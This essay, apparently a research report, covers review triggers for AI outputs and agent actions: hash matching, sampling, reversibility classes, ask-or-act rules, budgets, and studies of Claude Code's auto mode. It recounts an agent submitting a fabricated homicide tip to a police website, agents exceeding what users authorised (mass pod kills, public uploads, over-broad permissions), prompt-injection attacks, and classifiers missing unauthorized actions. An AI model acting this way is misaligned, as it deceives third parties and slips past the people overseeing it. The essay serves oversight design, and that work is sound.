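Suppose a platform has stored decisions against 1,000 clusters and compares each of ten million daily uploads with all of them, making ten billion comparisons a day. If one comparison in a million produces a false match, checking the resulting 10,000 matches by hand at 30 seconds each takes 83 hours. Skipping the check means removing about 10,000 acceptable posts a day. If a looser setting raises the share of variants caught from 80% to 95% but makes false matches ten times as common, checking them takes 833 hours, as long as reviewing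 the top 1% of outputs.

Clusters can also drift. If the software adds an item whenever it resembles any existing member, a cluster that starts with a false claim can, through a series of small differences, come to include the news report that corrects it. Comparing every new item with the one the reviewer judged avoids this but misses some distant variants.

A correct match can still lead to a wrong removal when the context differs. Facebook banned the Christchurch footage even in news reports, so one decision could apply to every copy. But for most misleading clips, a copy posted to debunk the claim is acceptable, so holding such matches for review is safer than deleting them automatically.

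In Britain, Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) recommends that certain platforms compare public images with a database of known intimate image abuse, regardless of how many views the images get. Platforms should do this before people can see the images or as soon as practicable afterwards. If nobody has verified that a database entry shows abuse, the platform should review the first match instead of removing it automatically. People should also check an appropriate proportion of all matches, and the platform should reconsider the balance between missed and mistaken matches at least every six months. According to SWGfL's *Preventing and Responding to Intimate Image Abuse*, platforms were to have measures against such images in place by 30 September 2026.

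Matching can't stop a new image the first time someone posts it. A picture that Grok has just made matches nothing in the database, so the person it targets has to find it or hear about it before matching can block copies.

### Audiences that no platform can count

An encrypted messaging service can't read what its users send, so it can't review a message no matter how many people receive it. It could attach a counter to each forwarded message and restrict forwarding once the count gets high, but this would slow all popular messages regardless of their content. Users could also reset the counter by copying the text into a new message.

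Content can also reach its audience on another service. X's restrictions applied to the Grok account on X, but Grok's standalone app continued to generate images that undressed real people, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. X can't count the views of those images when people share them elsewhere.

Companies can partly make up for this by sharing hashes. After Christchurch, Facebook shared hashes of more than 800 versions of the video with other members of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry group. Those members could then recognise the versions at upload, whatever the video's audience elsewhere. Hash sharing works only for material that someone has already identified, and only on services that can examine uploads.

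A check at generation has an advantage here because it applies wherever the output goes. If xAI had built the restriction into the image model itself, it would have covered the app as well as X. However, such a check covers only the outputs of one company's model.

### How random sampling measures what the trigger misses

A platform can estimate how much harm its reach threshold misses by having people check a random sample of the items that didn't trigger review. It can't learn this from the reviewed items alone.

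Suppose a share θ of these outputs break the rules, and reviewers check n of them. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the system that Pinterest runs daily and give an approximate 95% margin of error for rare violations:

h = 1.96 × √(θ/n).

Solving for the sample size gives

n = 3.84 × θ/h².

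To measure a share of about 0.1% to within a fifth of its value, h has to be 0.02%, which requires about 96,000 items. The next table gives other cases and the reviewer time for each, at 30 seconds per item.

| Share that breaks the rules | Sample for a margin of ±50% | Sample for a margin of ±20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,540 (13 hours) | 9,600 (80 hours) |
| 0.1% | 15,400 (128 hours) | 96,000 (800 hours) |
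| 0.01% | 154,000 (1,280 hours) | 960,000 (8,000 hours) |

Precision depends on the number of violations in the sample. A 20% margin of error always requires about 96 violations, so people must check more items when violations are rarer. If a sample of n items contains no violations, the true share is probably below 3/n.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate used this method on Grok. It identified 101 sexualised images of children in a random sample of 20,000 images, according to The New York Times' *Musk’s AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*. Scaling up to all of Grok's images in that period gave an estimate of more than 23,000, which view counts could not have produced. With 101 cases, the margin of error is about 20%, so the true number was probably between 19,000 and 28,000, if the labels were right.

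Small samples can give false reassurance about a machine screen. To test Qwen3.5, Fontana and colleagues had people label 100 conversations it had flagged and 100 it had cleared. They reported that it found about 98% of the positive cases and concluded that it had probably missed few. The 98% figure corresponds to roughly one missed case among the 100 cleared conversations. But the model had cleared 47,398 conversations in all, so if that case was genuine, the best estimate is about 470 missed cases, nearly a third as many as the study confirmed. The 95% range is about a dozen to 2,600. To measure a 1% miss rate to within a fifth of its value, people would have had to label 9,600 cleared conversations.

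The platform also has to decide how to draw the sample. If every view has the same chance of selection, an item with 5,000 views is as likely to appear as 500 items with ten views each combined. Sampling by view suits an estimate of prevalence. For harm that is complete once a single person receives the output, every item should have the same chance of selection, or the sample will contain hardly any of the outputs that matter.

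Pinterest gets more information from each label by selecting items more often when they have many views or a high risk score. It then weights each item in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, so the extra suspicious items don't inflate the estimate. Dobi and colleagues report that samples selected using risk scores contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples selected by views alone. The method helps less with violations that the risk model fails to recognise, because it still rarely selects them.

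Pinterest uses language models to label the sample, at about 5% of the cost of human labels. When violations are rare, wrongful flags can inflate the estimate a great deal. Suppose 0.1% of views are violating, and the model catches 90% of violations but wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable items. It will report 0.19%, nearly double the true share. If people have measured both error rates on a random subsample, the platform can correct the result:

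true share = (reported share − wrongful flag rate) / (share caught − wrongful flag rate).

Here that is (0.19% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%), which gives back 0.1%.

### Combining the checks

The usual remedy for all these gaps is to make reach one of several triggers for review. Software screens every output. People review suspected violations in the most severe categories regardless of audience size, check a random sample of the rest, and allocate most of their remaining time by reach. Meta seeks a similar balance within a single queue by adding a constant to each post's predicted views when it calculates integrity value.

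For the platform with ten million outputs a day, such a design could look like this, assuming that software flags 20,000 outputs as possibly severe and that people check every doubtful match:

| Check | Items reviewed a day | Reviewer hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected severe violations, at any reach | 20,000 | 167 |
| Items and clusters that pass the reach trigger | 100,000 | 833 |
| Doubtful matches with earlier decisions | 10,000 | 83 |
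| Random sample of everything else | 3,200 | 27 |

The total is 1,110 hours of work, which would take about 139 people and is 1.3% of the work of checking everything. The daily samples add up to 96,000 items in a month, enough to measure a 0.1% violation rate to within a fifth of its value.

The random sample covers only 0.03% of outputs, so it protects almost no one until the platform has used it to retrain the software or add a severe category. The severe queue can also miss harmful outputs, because a person sees only those the software has flagged.

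The design is also harder to apply to private chatbots than to public posts. People choose to publish their posts, but 3,200 random chatbot conversations a day would include medical worries and family quarrels that users expected nobody to read. A company could have software label the sample and report only the totals, but people would still need to read some conversations to measure the software's errors. The company could limit that reading to users who have agreed to it, but those users may differ from everyone else, and someone hiding a crisis seems especially unlikely to agree.

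## What reach means when the output is an action

For AI agents, the equivalent of a post's reach is the scope of an action. A post gains its audience over hours or days, so a reach trigger can fire while most of the harm is still preventable. But an agent can email 10,000 customers with a single command, and all the messages will have been sent before anyone counts the recipients. Purchases, deletions and software deployments can also take full effect at once.

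An approval gate for these actions therefore has to use *predicted* scope, an estimate made before the agent acts of how much the action could affect. Engineers can sometimes make the effect gradual again by sending the first 100 emails and waiting for complaints before sending the other 9,900, or by installing new software on 1% of servers first. This doesn't help with an action that has only one step, such as signing a contract.

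### Measuring scope in advance

The number of people contacted is the easiest measure to compute. Software can count the recipients before sending, but it must expand mailing lists first, because a single address may reach 10,000 people. The count doesn't measure what those people receive, however. *LatentRiskBench* (2026), a benchmark for business agents, describes a routine transfer of a promotional email that was risky only because the draft contained internal prices and was going to an outside marketing platform. An automated audit for such problems cost about 0.28 cents per action and typically took 0.43 seconds.

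For records, the system can count the rows a command would change before running it. An instruction to delete inactive customers might match 40 rows or four million. For connected systems, it needs a map of which services depend on which others. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) uses such a map to calculate the "blast radius" of a repair to an online service:

blast radius = sum over nearby services of (weight × share of time degraded).

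The weights reflect how much traffic each service carries, and the degraded time comes from simulating the repair on a copy of the system. Suppose the repair is a restart that would slow a payment service with a weight of 0.5 for 20% of the simulated period, and a search service with a weight of 0.3 for 10% of it. The blast radius is then 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.13.

The money an action commits is the price times the quantity, plus any later payments the buyer can't cancel. A $50 monthly subscription with a three-year minimum commits $1,800.

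The most harm an agent can do depends on its permissions. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on trust and authorisation in agents, describes an approach that counts every resource an account can reach in a graph of permissions. An agent that reads one file with an administrator's password uses little of that access, but an attacker who took control of the agent could use all of it. Actions that grant new permissions deserve particular care because they increase what later actions can affect.

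### What counts as undoing an action

The last measure is how hard an action is to undo. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for full restoration. The system must have a complete record of the earlier state, the agent must be able to restore it without another person's help, and nobody outside may have seen or acted on the change. Deleting a public message fails the third condition, because people may already have read it. The two use these conditions to sort actions into five classes:

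| Class | What recovery involves | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act |
| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A further step with a known, limited cost gives an acceptable result | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time |
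| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or make up for the effect | Never act without explicit permission |

Undoing an action can itself cause harm. In one experiment, an agent edited a file and someone else then edited a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased the other person's work every time. A merging program removed only the agent's edit, but when both edits were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to sort out. An action can therefore become harder to undo as other people build on it, so the class assigned to it when the agent acted may no longer be right a day later.

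*POLAR* (2026) calculates reversibility instead of looking it up in a list. Before a call, it searches for another action that would reverse the call or compensate for it. An action scores highest if it can be reversed exactly, lower if it can only be partly compensated for, and zero if it has any external side effect.

### Where the grading proposals disagree

Most proposals published in 2025 and 2026 would let an agent take harmless, reversible actions on its own and make it stop before irreversible ones. They differ on whether to grade a tool or each use of it. *OpenAI Agent Design Patterns*, a summary of OpenAI's advice to developers, rates each tool as low, medium or high risk according to its reversibility, level of access and financial impact. This method is simple to run, but it gives an email to a colleague the same rating as an email to 10,000 customers. In *Magentic-UI* (2025),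 developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible, and a language model judges only the "maybe" cases. Waghmare and Sufi use fixed rules that can change an action's class according to the details of the call.

Sources also disagree about how much reversibility should count. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) calls it the most important criterion because it "converts an error into a cost." Waghmare and Sufi treat it as separate from severity, since an action can do serious damage before anyone compensates for it. Similarly, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, lists reversibility alongside factors such as access to sensitive data and how much error the field can tolerate. Weighing reversibility with other factors seems better, because an hour's outage at a hospital may permanently harm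 patients even if the computers are fully restored.

Payments show how the approaches differ. IMDA recommends human approval for irreversible actions, and its examples include making payments, permanently deleting data and sending communications. Under the five classes, a refundable payment could be R2, so an agent with a pre-approved budget could make it without asking anyone. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has a middle tier in which the user gets a notification and perhaps 30 seconds to cancel, which works only if the user sees the notification in time.

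Even people who share a scheme may apply it differently. Waghmare and Sufi used AI to help draft classes for 536 tools, and Sufi then rated 148 of them again. Only 75 of the new ratings matched the draft, and 67 were higher. The restorable class held 31 of the sampled tools in the draft but only two after Sufi's ratings. The share of sampled tools that would need permission or a budget rose from 57% to 79%. This is weak evidence about how often independent reviewers would disagree, because Sufi co-wrote the scheme and mostly approved ratings that an AI had proposed.

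Irreversible actions may be rare enough for people to check. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8% of about a million tool calls were irreversible. At that rate, a task with 50 calls would need 0.4 approvals on average. But Anthropic's model classified each call separately, so the estimate doesn't account for what several calls do together.

### When to ask a person

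A simple rule can combine these measures. Let p be the probability that an action is a mistake, L the loss that nobody can undo, and c the cost of asking a person. The agent should ask when

p × L > c.

*Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives a rule of this form, where L is the total loss from an error. The next table applies the rule to four actions, using invented figures. The last column is c/L, the probability of error above which asking is worthwhile.

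| Action | p | L | p × L | c | Decision | Ask if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a file | 5% | $1 | $0.05 | $2 | Act | Never |
| Emailing one official | 2% | $500 | $10 | $2 | Ask | 0.4% |
| Emailing 10,000 customers | 2% | $30,000 | $600 | $10 | Ask | 0.03% |
| Deleting a database without a backup | 0.1% | $2 million | $2,000 | $50 | Ask | 0.0025% |

Drafting a file has the highest probability of error but never justifies a question, because the user can fix or discard the draft. The email to an official has only one recipient, so a trigger based on the number of recipients would miss it. The loss it could cause depends on who reads it and what it commits the sender to.

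A tested backup changes the decision about the database. If restoring it would limit the loss to $20,000 from downtime and missing recent changes, the expected loss at p = 0.1% is $20, and the agent can act under the rule. But the decision reverses if p is above 0.25%, and few companies could estimate such a small probability that precisely. For the mass email, the estimate hardly matters, since the agent would have to be right more than 99.97% of the time to justify acting without asking.

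The rule holds only if the person catches every mistake. If they catch 80%, asking is worthwhile only when 0.8 × p × L is greater than c. If they approve everything, asking achieves nothing. The value of c also rises when people are busy, because each request delays others, as in the moderation queues described earlier.

*Metis AI* (2026) objects that calculations like this one underweight irreversible consequences, because they treat each decision as a single event and ignore the options it closes off. One response is to add a limit on the probability of serious harm, as *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) does. Suppose the chance of wrongly deleting the database is 0.002%. The expected loss is $40, so the simple rule lets the agent act. A second rule that requires permission whenever the chance of losing over $1 million exceeds 0.001% would still stop it.

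### Why agents shouldn't grade themselves

The rule depends on accurate estimates, and an agent's own estimates are unreliable. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 328 risky situations. Every model recognised the risk more than 98% of the time when it was described in general terms. The models recognised the danger in 60 to 88% of cases when shown a detailed record of an agent taking the risky action, but behaved completely safely in only 5 to 26% when they had to act as the agent themselves.

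These percentages don't measure how often agents fail in ordinary use, because the team chose situations in which an agent had already done something risky. The models also date from mid-2023 to early 2025, but the more capable ones did not have a clearly smaller gap between recognising a risk and avoiding it. Safe behaviour rose to between 45 and 80% when a second copy of the same model reviewed each proposed action, with a summary of the situation in general terms.

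The objection applies less to scope than to the probability of error. Ordinary software can count recipients, rows and dollars without asking the agent. *KAIJU* (2026) takes this approach, comparing each call's impact level with a fixed cap without using a language model. A company could estimate p from records of how often people had to correct similar actions. Some parts of L still need judgement, such as whether an email reveals something confidential, and an independent check of those parts is safer than relying on the agent's own opinion.

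### Small steps and repeated mistakes

A rule applied to each action separately can miss a large loss made up of small ones. If asking for review costs $2 and each of an agent's 1,000 emails has an expected loss of $1, the agent never asks, although the total expected loss is $1,000. Repetition can also change the kind of harm. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has permission to restart a service. One restart is harmless, but an attacker who tricks the agent into restarting it repeatedly can keep the service offline.

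Some steps can also be harmful only in combination, such as reading private data and then contacting an outside website. Waghmare and Sufi tested a guard for this on recorded runs. Once the agent has read data, the guard requests approval before any call that could send data outside, unless the destination is on an approved list. The runs included 29 attacks that they could link to a particular action. The guard would have paused all 29, while a rule that requested approval only before changes would have paused 18. Across 1,209 normal runs, the guard would have made 1,904 requests, compared with 1,895 under the other rule. All 11 extra attacks involved fetching web pages, so the result depends on treating a page request as a possible leak.

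Many agents can also make the same mistake at once. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance of making a certain error on a given day. If their errors are independent, about ten agents make it each day, and more than 20 rarely do. If they all run the same model and fail together, all 1,000 make the error on an average of one day in 100, and none do on the other days. The average is ten errors a day in both cases, so the ask-or-act rule gives the same result, but a company that can survive about ten errors a day might not survive 1,000 at once.

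Using several models reduces this risk less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or share a developer or architecture. A second model that checks the first may therefore miss some of the errors it would make itself.

### Cumulative budgets

A cumulative budget limits the total effect of many actions. Du and colleagues set budgets for each task. Some come from the user's request, such as a maximum of three emails, and the system blocks any call that would break them. Others come from past runs of similar tasks. For example, the system counts the data-changing calls in normal runs and sets the limit at the 95th percentile. Each time an agent would exceed this limit, the system warns it to reconsider and then raises the limit by half. After three warnings the limit is 3.4 times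 the original, so it slows a persistent agent but doesn't firmly stop it.

On the hardest of four benchmarks, the full system reduced the success rate of attacks from 38.7% to 16.5%. On the other three, the rate was at most 1.4%. The system also restricts which tools an agent can use and whom it can contact, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the budgets.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated budgets shared by many agents. Fifty purchasing agents could each place orders of up to $50,000 for a company willing to risk $250,000 a day. A price alert then prompted them all to try to buy at once. On average, the company could recover 75% of a purchase's value. When the only limits were on individual agents, the company's unrecoverable losses exceeded its daily limit in all 300 runs, averaging 2.4 times that limit. With 1,000 agents, all making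 purchases within the rules, losses reached 48 times the daily limit.

In the budgeted version, separate software reserves 52% of each purchase's value, a cautious estimate of the loss, before the agent can buy. It refuses the purchase if the reservation would exceed what remains in the budget for the agent, its workflow or the whole company. The company's $250,000 budget therefore covers about $481,000 of purchases. At the average recovery rate, the loss on these is about $120,000, or 48% of the budget. Splitting a purchase into smaller ones doesn't help an attacker much, because together they use up the same amount of budget.

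The pair also tested a circuit breaker that stopped all the agents once observed losses reached the limit. With instant information, losses ended at 1.03 times the limit. With information delayed by the length of the buying rush, they reached 2.2 times the limit, hardly better than with no breaker. A trigger that works reasonably well for a spreading post can come too late for purchases.

Budgets also block useful work. In the simulation, all routine purchases before the rush went through, but only 14% of those during it did, and later purchases had to wait for a new budget. A budget can also fail to limit losses if its prices are wrong. When the price alert also cut the recovery rate from 75% to 25%, losses exceeded the limit in 59% of runs while the accounts still showed the company within it.

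Neither system sets a budget for each model, but similar accounting could work across companies. Suppose a new model version misreads refund policies at 500 companies and costs each of them $2,000. Every company might stay within its own budget while the total loss reached $1 million. The model's provider is best placed to notice the problem, but it may not have enough information. Anthropic, for instance, can't reliably tell which requests from its business customers belong to the same session.

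### Errors that pass from agent to agent

When agents work together, one agent's output becomes another's input. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes how an agent may accept a flawed result without question and build on it, so that a small error grows at each step. IMDA gives the example of a made-up inventory figure that leads later steps to order far too much or too little.

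This is a form of amplification, and errors multiply when each one produces more than one other on average. Suppose each agent passes its result to three others, and each recipient accepts an error half the time. One error then produces 1.5 more on average, and the fifth round produces about 7.6 new errors. If checks reduce the acceptance rate to 30%, each error produces only 0.9 more, and the errors eventually die out. Real systems are less uniform, and *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) finds that the spread depends on how the agents are connected and where the error enters.

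Instructions can spread in a similar way. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler examined recorded test runs in which agents working on different tasks encountered the same malicious instruction in a shared resource. On average, 84% of the agents in each group then took the same kind of external action. The agents didn't have to pass the instruction to each other.

Early errors matter most when everything later depends on them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites Barrak's study of a system with a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed initial plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. Some evidence also suggests that people benefit from checking agents' work before the end. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and Gupta, 2025), 48 participants supervised agents and repaired their mistakes. Confirming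 work at intermediate points reduced completion time by 13.54% compared with confirming only at the end.

Information shared among agents is more like a post than a single purchase is, because its use builds up over time. A company could count how many agents or pending decisions rely on a plan, a stock figure or a stored instruction, and have a person check it when the count passes a threshold. A check at that point can still prevent later harm. Correcting a faulty item wouldn't reverse actions that had already relied on it, so the company would also need to trace those actions.

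## Approval gates for AI agents in practice

The best published evidence on approval gates comes from coding agents, which write and run software for a developer. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, its coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask the user for approval before every file change and shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). This is equivalent to reviewing every post at generation. Anthropic has since measured how well people review these requests, and in August 2026 it made a different design the default for its Pro, Max and Team plans.

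### What people do when an agent keeps asking

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because most commands are harmless. If 3% of commands were dangerous and users rejected exactly those, they would also approve 97%.

To find out, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment, without telling them what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Anthropic also ran the same commands past an automatic classifier. The published totals are enough to work out how often the two agreed:

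| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, but would have caught about 16 if their errors had been unrelated to the classifier's. This overlap in what they missed is large enough that having a person check every command adds almost nothing to the classifier. Meta's comparison of human and AI moderators left out this overlap.

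The testers weren't protecting their own work, so a developer with a live customer database would probably be more careful. That difference doesn't as easily explain why testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

A gate that rarely prompts the user can therefore catch more dangerous commands than one that always does, even though some never reach a person. If software flags 89% of dangerous commands for the user, the user has to catch only 19% of those to match the 17% of all dangerous commands that testers caught when they were fresh. Someone who sees two prompts a day, each with a reason attached, could probably do that, though Anthropic didn't test it.

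Users also bypass approval gates. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts. By June 2026, about 43% of command-line users of Claude Code had written rules that always allow programs such as Python. This effectively permits nearly everything, since a Python program can delete files or send data anywhere. If dangerous commands are as common in sessions without prompts as in the others, even a perfect reviewer would miss a quarter of them.

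People seem to look harder at larger decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Many of those rejections must be about taste rather than danger, so 39% isn't the rate at which users catch dangerous plans. It does suggest that people will read a description of what an agent intends to do, even if they stop reading its individual commands after the first few dozen.

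### Letting software decide when to ask

Anthropic calls its replacement auto mode. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the source of the earlier 93% approval rate, explains how the mode sorts actions. Claude can read and search files without a check. It can also edit files in the project folder without a check, because developers can inspect and undo those edits through version control. Nearly everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier built on a language model.

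A fast filter first answers yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the filter blocks a call, the model reviews it again and reasons before deciding. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless calls, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But among 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, adding the second stage raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the two stages could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

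Even with a false positive rate of 0.4%, most of auto mode's blocks may be mistakes. If one call in 1,000 is dangerous, 10,000 calls lead to about eight correct blocks and 40 wrong ones. Asking a person about each block would mean five unnecessary questions for every useful one. Auto mode instead returns the refusal to Claude, which usually finds a safer way or asks the user. Claude Code goes back to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

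If wrong blocks were independent, the chance of any three given calls all being wrongly blocked would be about one in 16 million. Three blocks in a row therefore almost certainly mean that the agent keeps attempting something risky or that the classifier has misunderstood the whole task. Either is a good reason to bring in a person. The limit of 20 blocks is less reliable in very long sessions, because wrong blocks alone would reach it after about 5,000 calls. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as under the previous default.

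The classifier sees the user's messages and Claude's actions but not Claude's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. Its main remaining weakness is misjudging what the user has authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks Claude to clean up a pull request (a proposed change to shared code) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

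A spring 2026 stress test of Claude Code's auto mode used 128 scenarios that varied, among other things, how many objects an action could affect. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority, or 81%, and blocked 22 of the 111 acceptable ones. The breakdown implies that 51 of the misses never reached the classifier because auto mode allows those kinds of actions automatically. The classifier still missed 70% of the unauthorized actions it checked.

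Auto mode missed 11% of dangerous commands in the tester study and 81% in the stress test, largely because the tests posed different problems. A command that wipes a disk looks dangerous whatever the user asked for, but deleting 40 records looks ordinary unless it is checked against the user's intent to delete one. The classifier is therefore least reliable at judging whether an action goes beyond what the user wanted, which is the judgment a scope rule requires. Counting the affected items could help, at least when the request states a number.

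OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature called Auto-review. Trajectory Labs, an outside company that Anthropic hired, tested both products with 72 *prompt injections*, which hide an attacker's instructions in material that the agent reads, and tried each one ten times. The attacks succeeded 19% of the time when Codex had full access and 5.8% of the time with Auto-review, which OpenAI has since updated. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But they succeeded only 0.09% of the time when Claude ran with no gate, so Claude's result reflects the models' own resistance far more than the gate.

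Evidence from ordinary use also favours auto mode. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, which could explain part of the difference.

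Anthropic staff told the programmer Simon Willison that nearly everyone at the company uses auto mode. Three actions that auto mode blocked there show why one measure of scope isn't enough. In the first, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs), which a count of affected systems would have caught. In the second, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. That involved one file and one destination, so only a rule about who could read the report would have helped. In the third, someone requested read-only access to billing and Claude chose a role with full control of the account, so the relevant measure was the permissions the role would have granted.

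Developers of consumer agents also have to choose when the agent should ask for approval. OpenAI designed Operator, the web-browsing agent it released in January 2025, to request approval before significant steps such as placing an order or sending an email. Like the tool ratings described earlier, this kind of gate depends on the type of action, regardless of its size. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps as well. The published measurements come from Claude Code, so they are weak evidence of how well the classifier judges a purchase or an email.

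### Code that anyone can write and few can release

Software development is the closest existing example of review at the point of amplification. An agent can fill a developer's own copy of a project with bad code and harm almost nobody. The code starts to matter when someone merges it into the version that colleagues share, and matters more when the company releases it to customers.

Auto mode follows the same division. Edits inside the project need no check, but the default rules block Claude from pushing changes directly to the shared main branch or deploying them to live systems. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. At Nuro, a self-driving technology company, agents work overnight and leave finished pull requests for engineers to review in the morning.

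After the merge, a *staged rollout* adds another check. Suppose a service has a million users who each make ten requests an hour, and 0.1% of requests fail. A new version has passed tests and human review but contains a fault that raises the failure rate to 0.3%. Engineers first give the new version to 1% of users, or 10,000 people, and leave everyone else on the old one.

Software then compares the two groups. After an hour, the new version has handled 100,000 requests and failed about 300 times, whereas the old version would have failed about 100 times. Chance alone would rarely change that figure of 100 by more than 20, so the fault is obvious. The failures exceed a limit that the team set beforehand, so the system returns the 10,000 users to the old version. If the failure rates had matched, the team would have given the new version to 10% of users, then half, then everyone, with the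 same comparison at each stage.

The fault caused about 200 extra failures. Releasing to everyone would have caused 20,000 in the same hour. But the small group has to be large enough to measure the fault's effect. With only 1,000 requests, the team would be comparing about three failures with one, a difference that could easily be chance.

Rare faults are harder to catch. If the new version corrupts a customer's record once in a million requests, running it for an hour on 1% of users has a 10% chance of producing at least one case. Running it for a full day raises that chance to 91%, but the team will notice only if something checks the records. Restoring the old version prevents further corruption but does not repair the damaged record.

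Skipping the stages can cause widespread damage. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers without first trying it on a small share of them. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers had already crashed. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand. No AI agent was involved, but an agent with permission to deploy software could make the same mistake.

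Review before merging is limited by reviewers' time. Among Anthropic's business customers, developers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests, though some of the difference may come from productive developers adopting the feature sooner. If auto mode causes the full increase and each request takes as long to review as before, reviewers who were busy 75% of the time would be busy 94% of it, and the average turnaround would be four times as long under the simple queue formula. Reviewers who were already busy 80% of the time would have no spare time, and their backlog would keep growing.

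Work that arrives overnight also needs review all at once. If 40 pull requests are waiting at nine in the morning and two engineers split them, spending 15 minutes on each, they finish at two in the afternoon, having done nothing else. But an engineer who no longer answers 100 permission prompts a day, at ten seconds each, saves about 17 minutes, enough for about one careful review.

A backlog of code does less harm than a backlog of posts, since unmerged code doesn't reach customers while it waits. The greater risk is that engineers rush to clear it. Anthropic counted the extra pull requests but not how many later caused failures, so the 25% increase could have come with more or fewer faults per change.

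### One false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about unsolved killings. The model was making up example tasks for randomly chosen webpages and carrying them out as part of an automated test, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). It wrote that it might have information and that it remembered seeing "someone matching the description" near a particular street. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the website contained no description of the killer.

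The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), Anthropic told the police on 7 October. That was 81 days after the submission, and the police called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the case with others that it says had minimal real-world impact. That is a fair description of the outcome, but the impact was minimal because of a spam filter that Anthropic did not run.

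Most measures of scope would have let the tip through:

| Measure | Value for the tip | Would a gate have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| People contacted | One police website | No |
| Existing records changed | None | No |
| Money committed | None | No |
| Service disruption | None | No |
| Access required | A public form, no login | No |
| Reversibility | The agent can't withdraw it | Yes |
| Destination | An outside site that nobody had approved | Yes |
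| Likely use of the message | A murder investigation | Yes |

The measures that work concern who receives the message and what they may do with it. If the tip had reached detectives and they had spent four hours on it at $75 an hour, the loss would have been $300. If asking a person costs $2, the ask-or-act rule then requires asking whenever the chance of a mistake is above 0.7%. That chance was close to 100%, since Claude knew nothing about the case. A company that had instead estimated the loss at $1 per recipient would never have asked.

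A gate on every form would have caught the tip but added work for reviewers. If the test covered 10,000 webpages and the agent tried to submit a form on one in 20, people would have to review 500 requests, which would take a little over four hours at 30 seconds each. Anthropic's experiment suggests that someone who answered them in one sitting would soon be approving nearly everything. Blocking every submission with software would have taken less work, and nobody needed the test forms to arrive. It would also have prevented another case, in which Claude submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before the last step.

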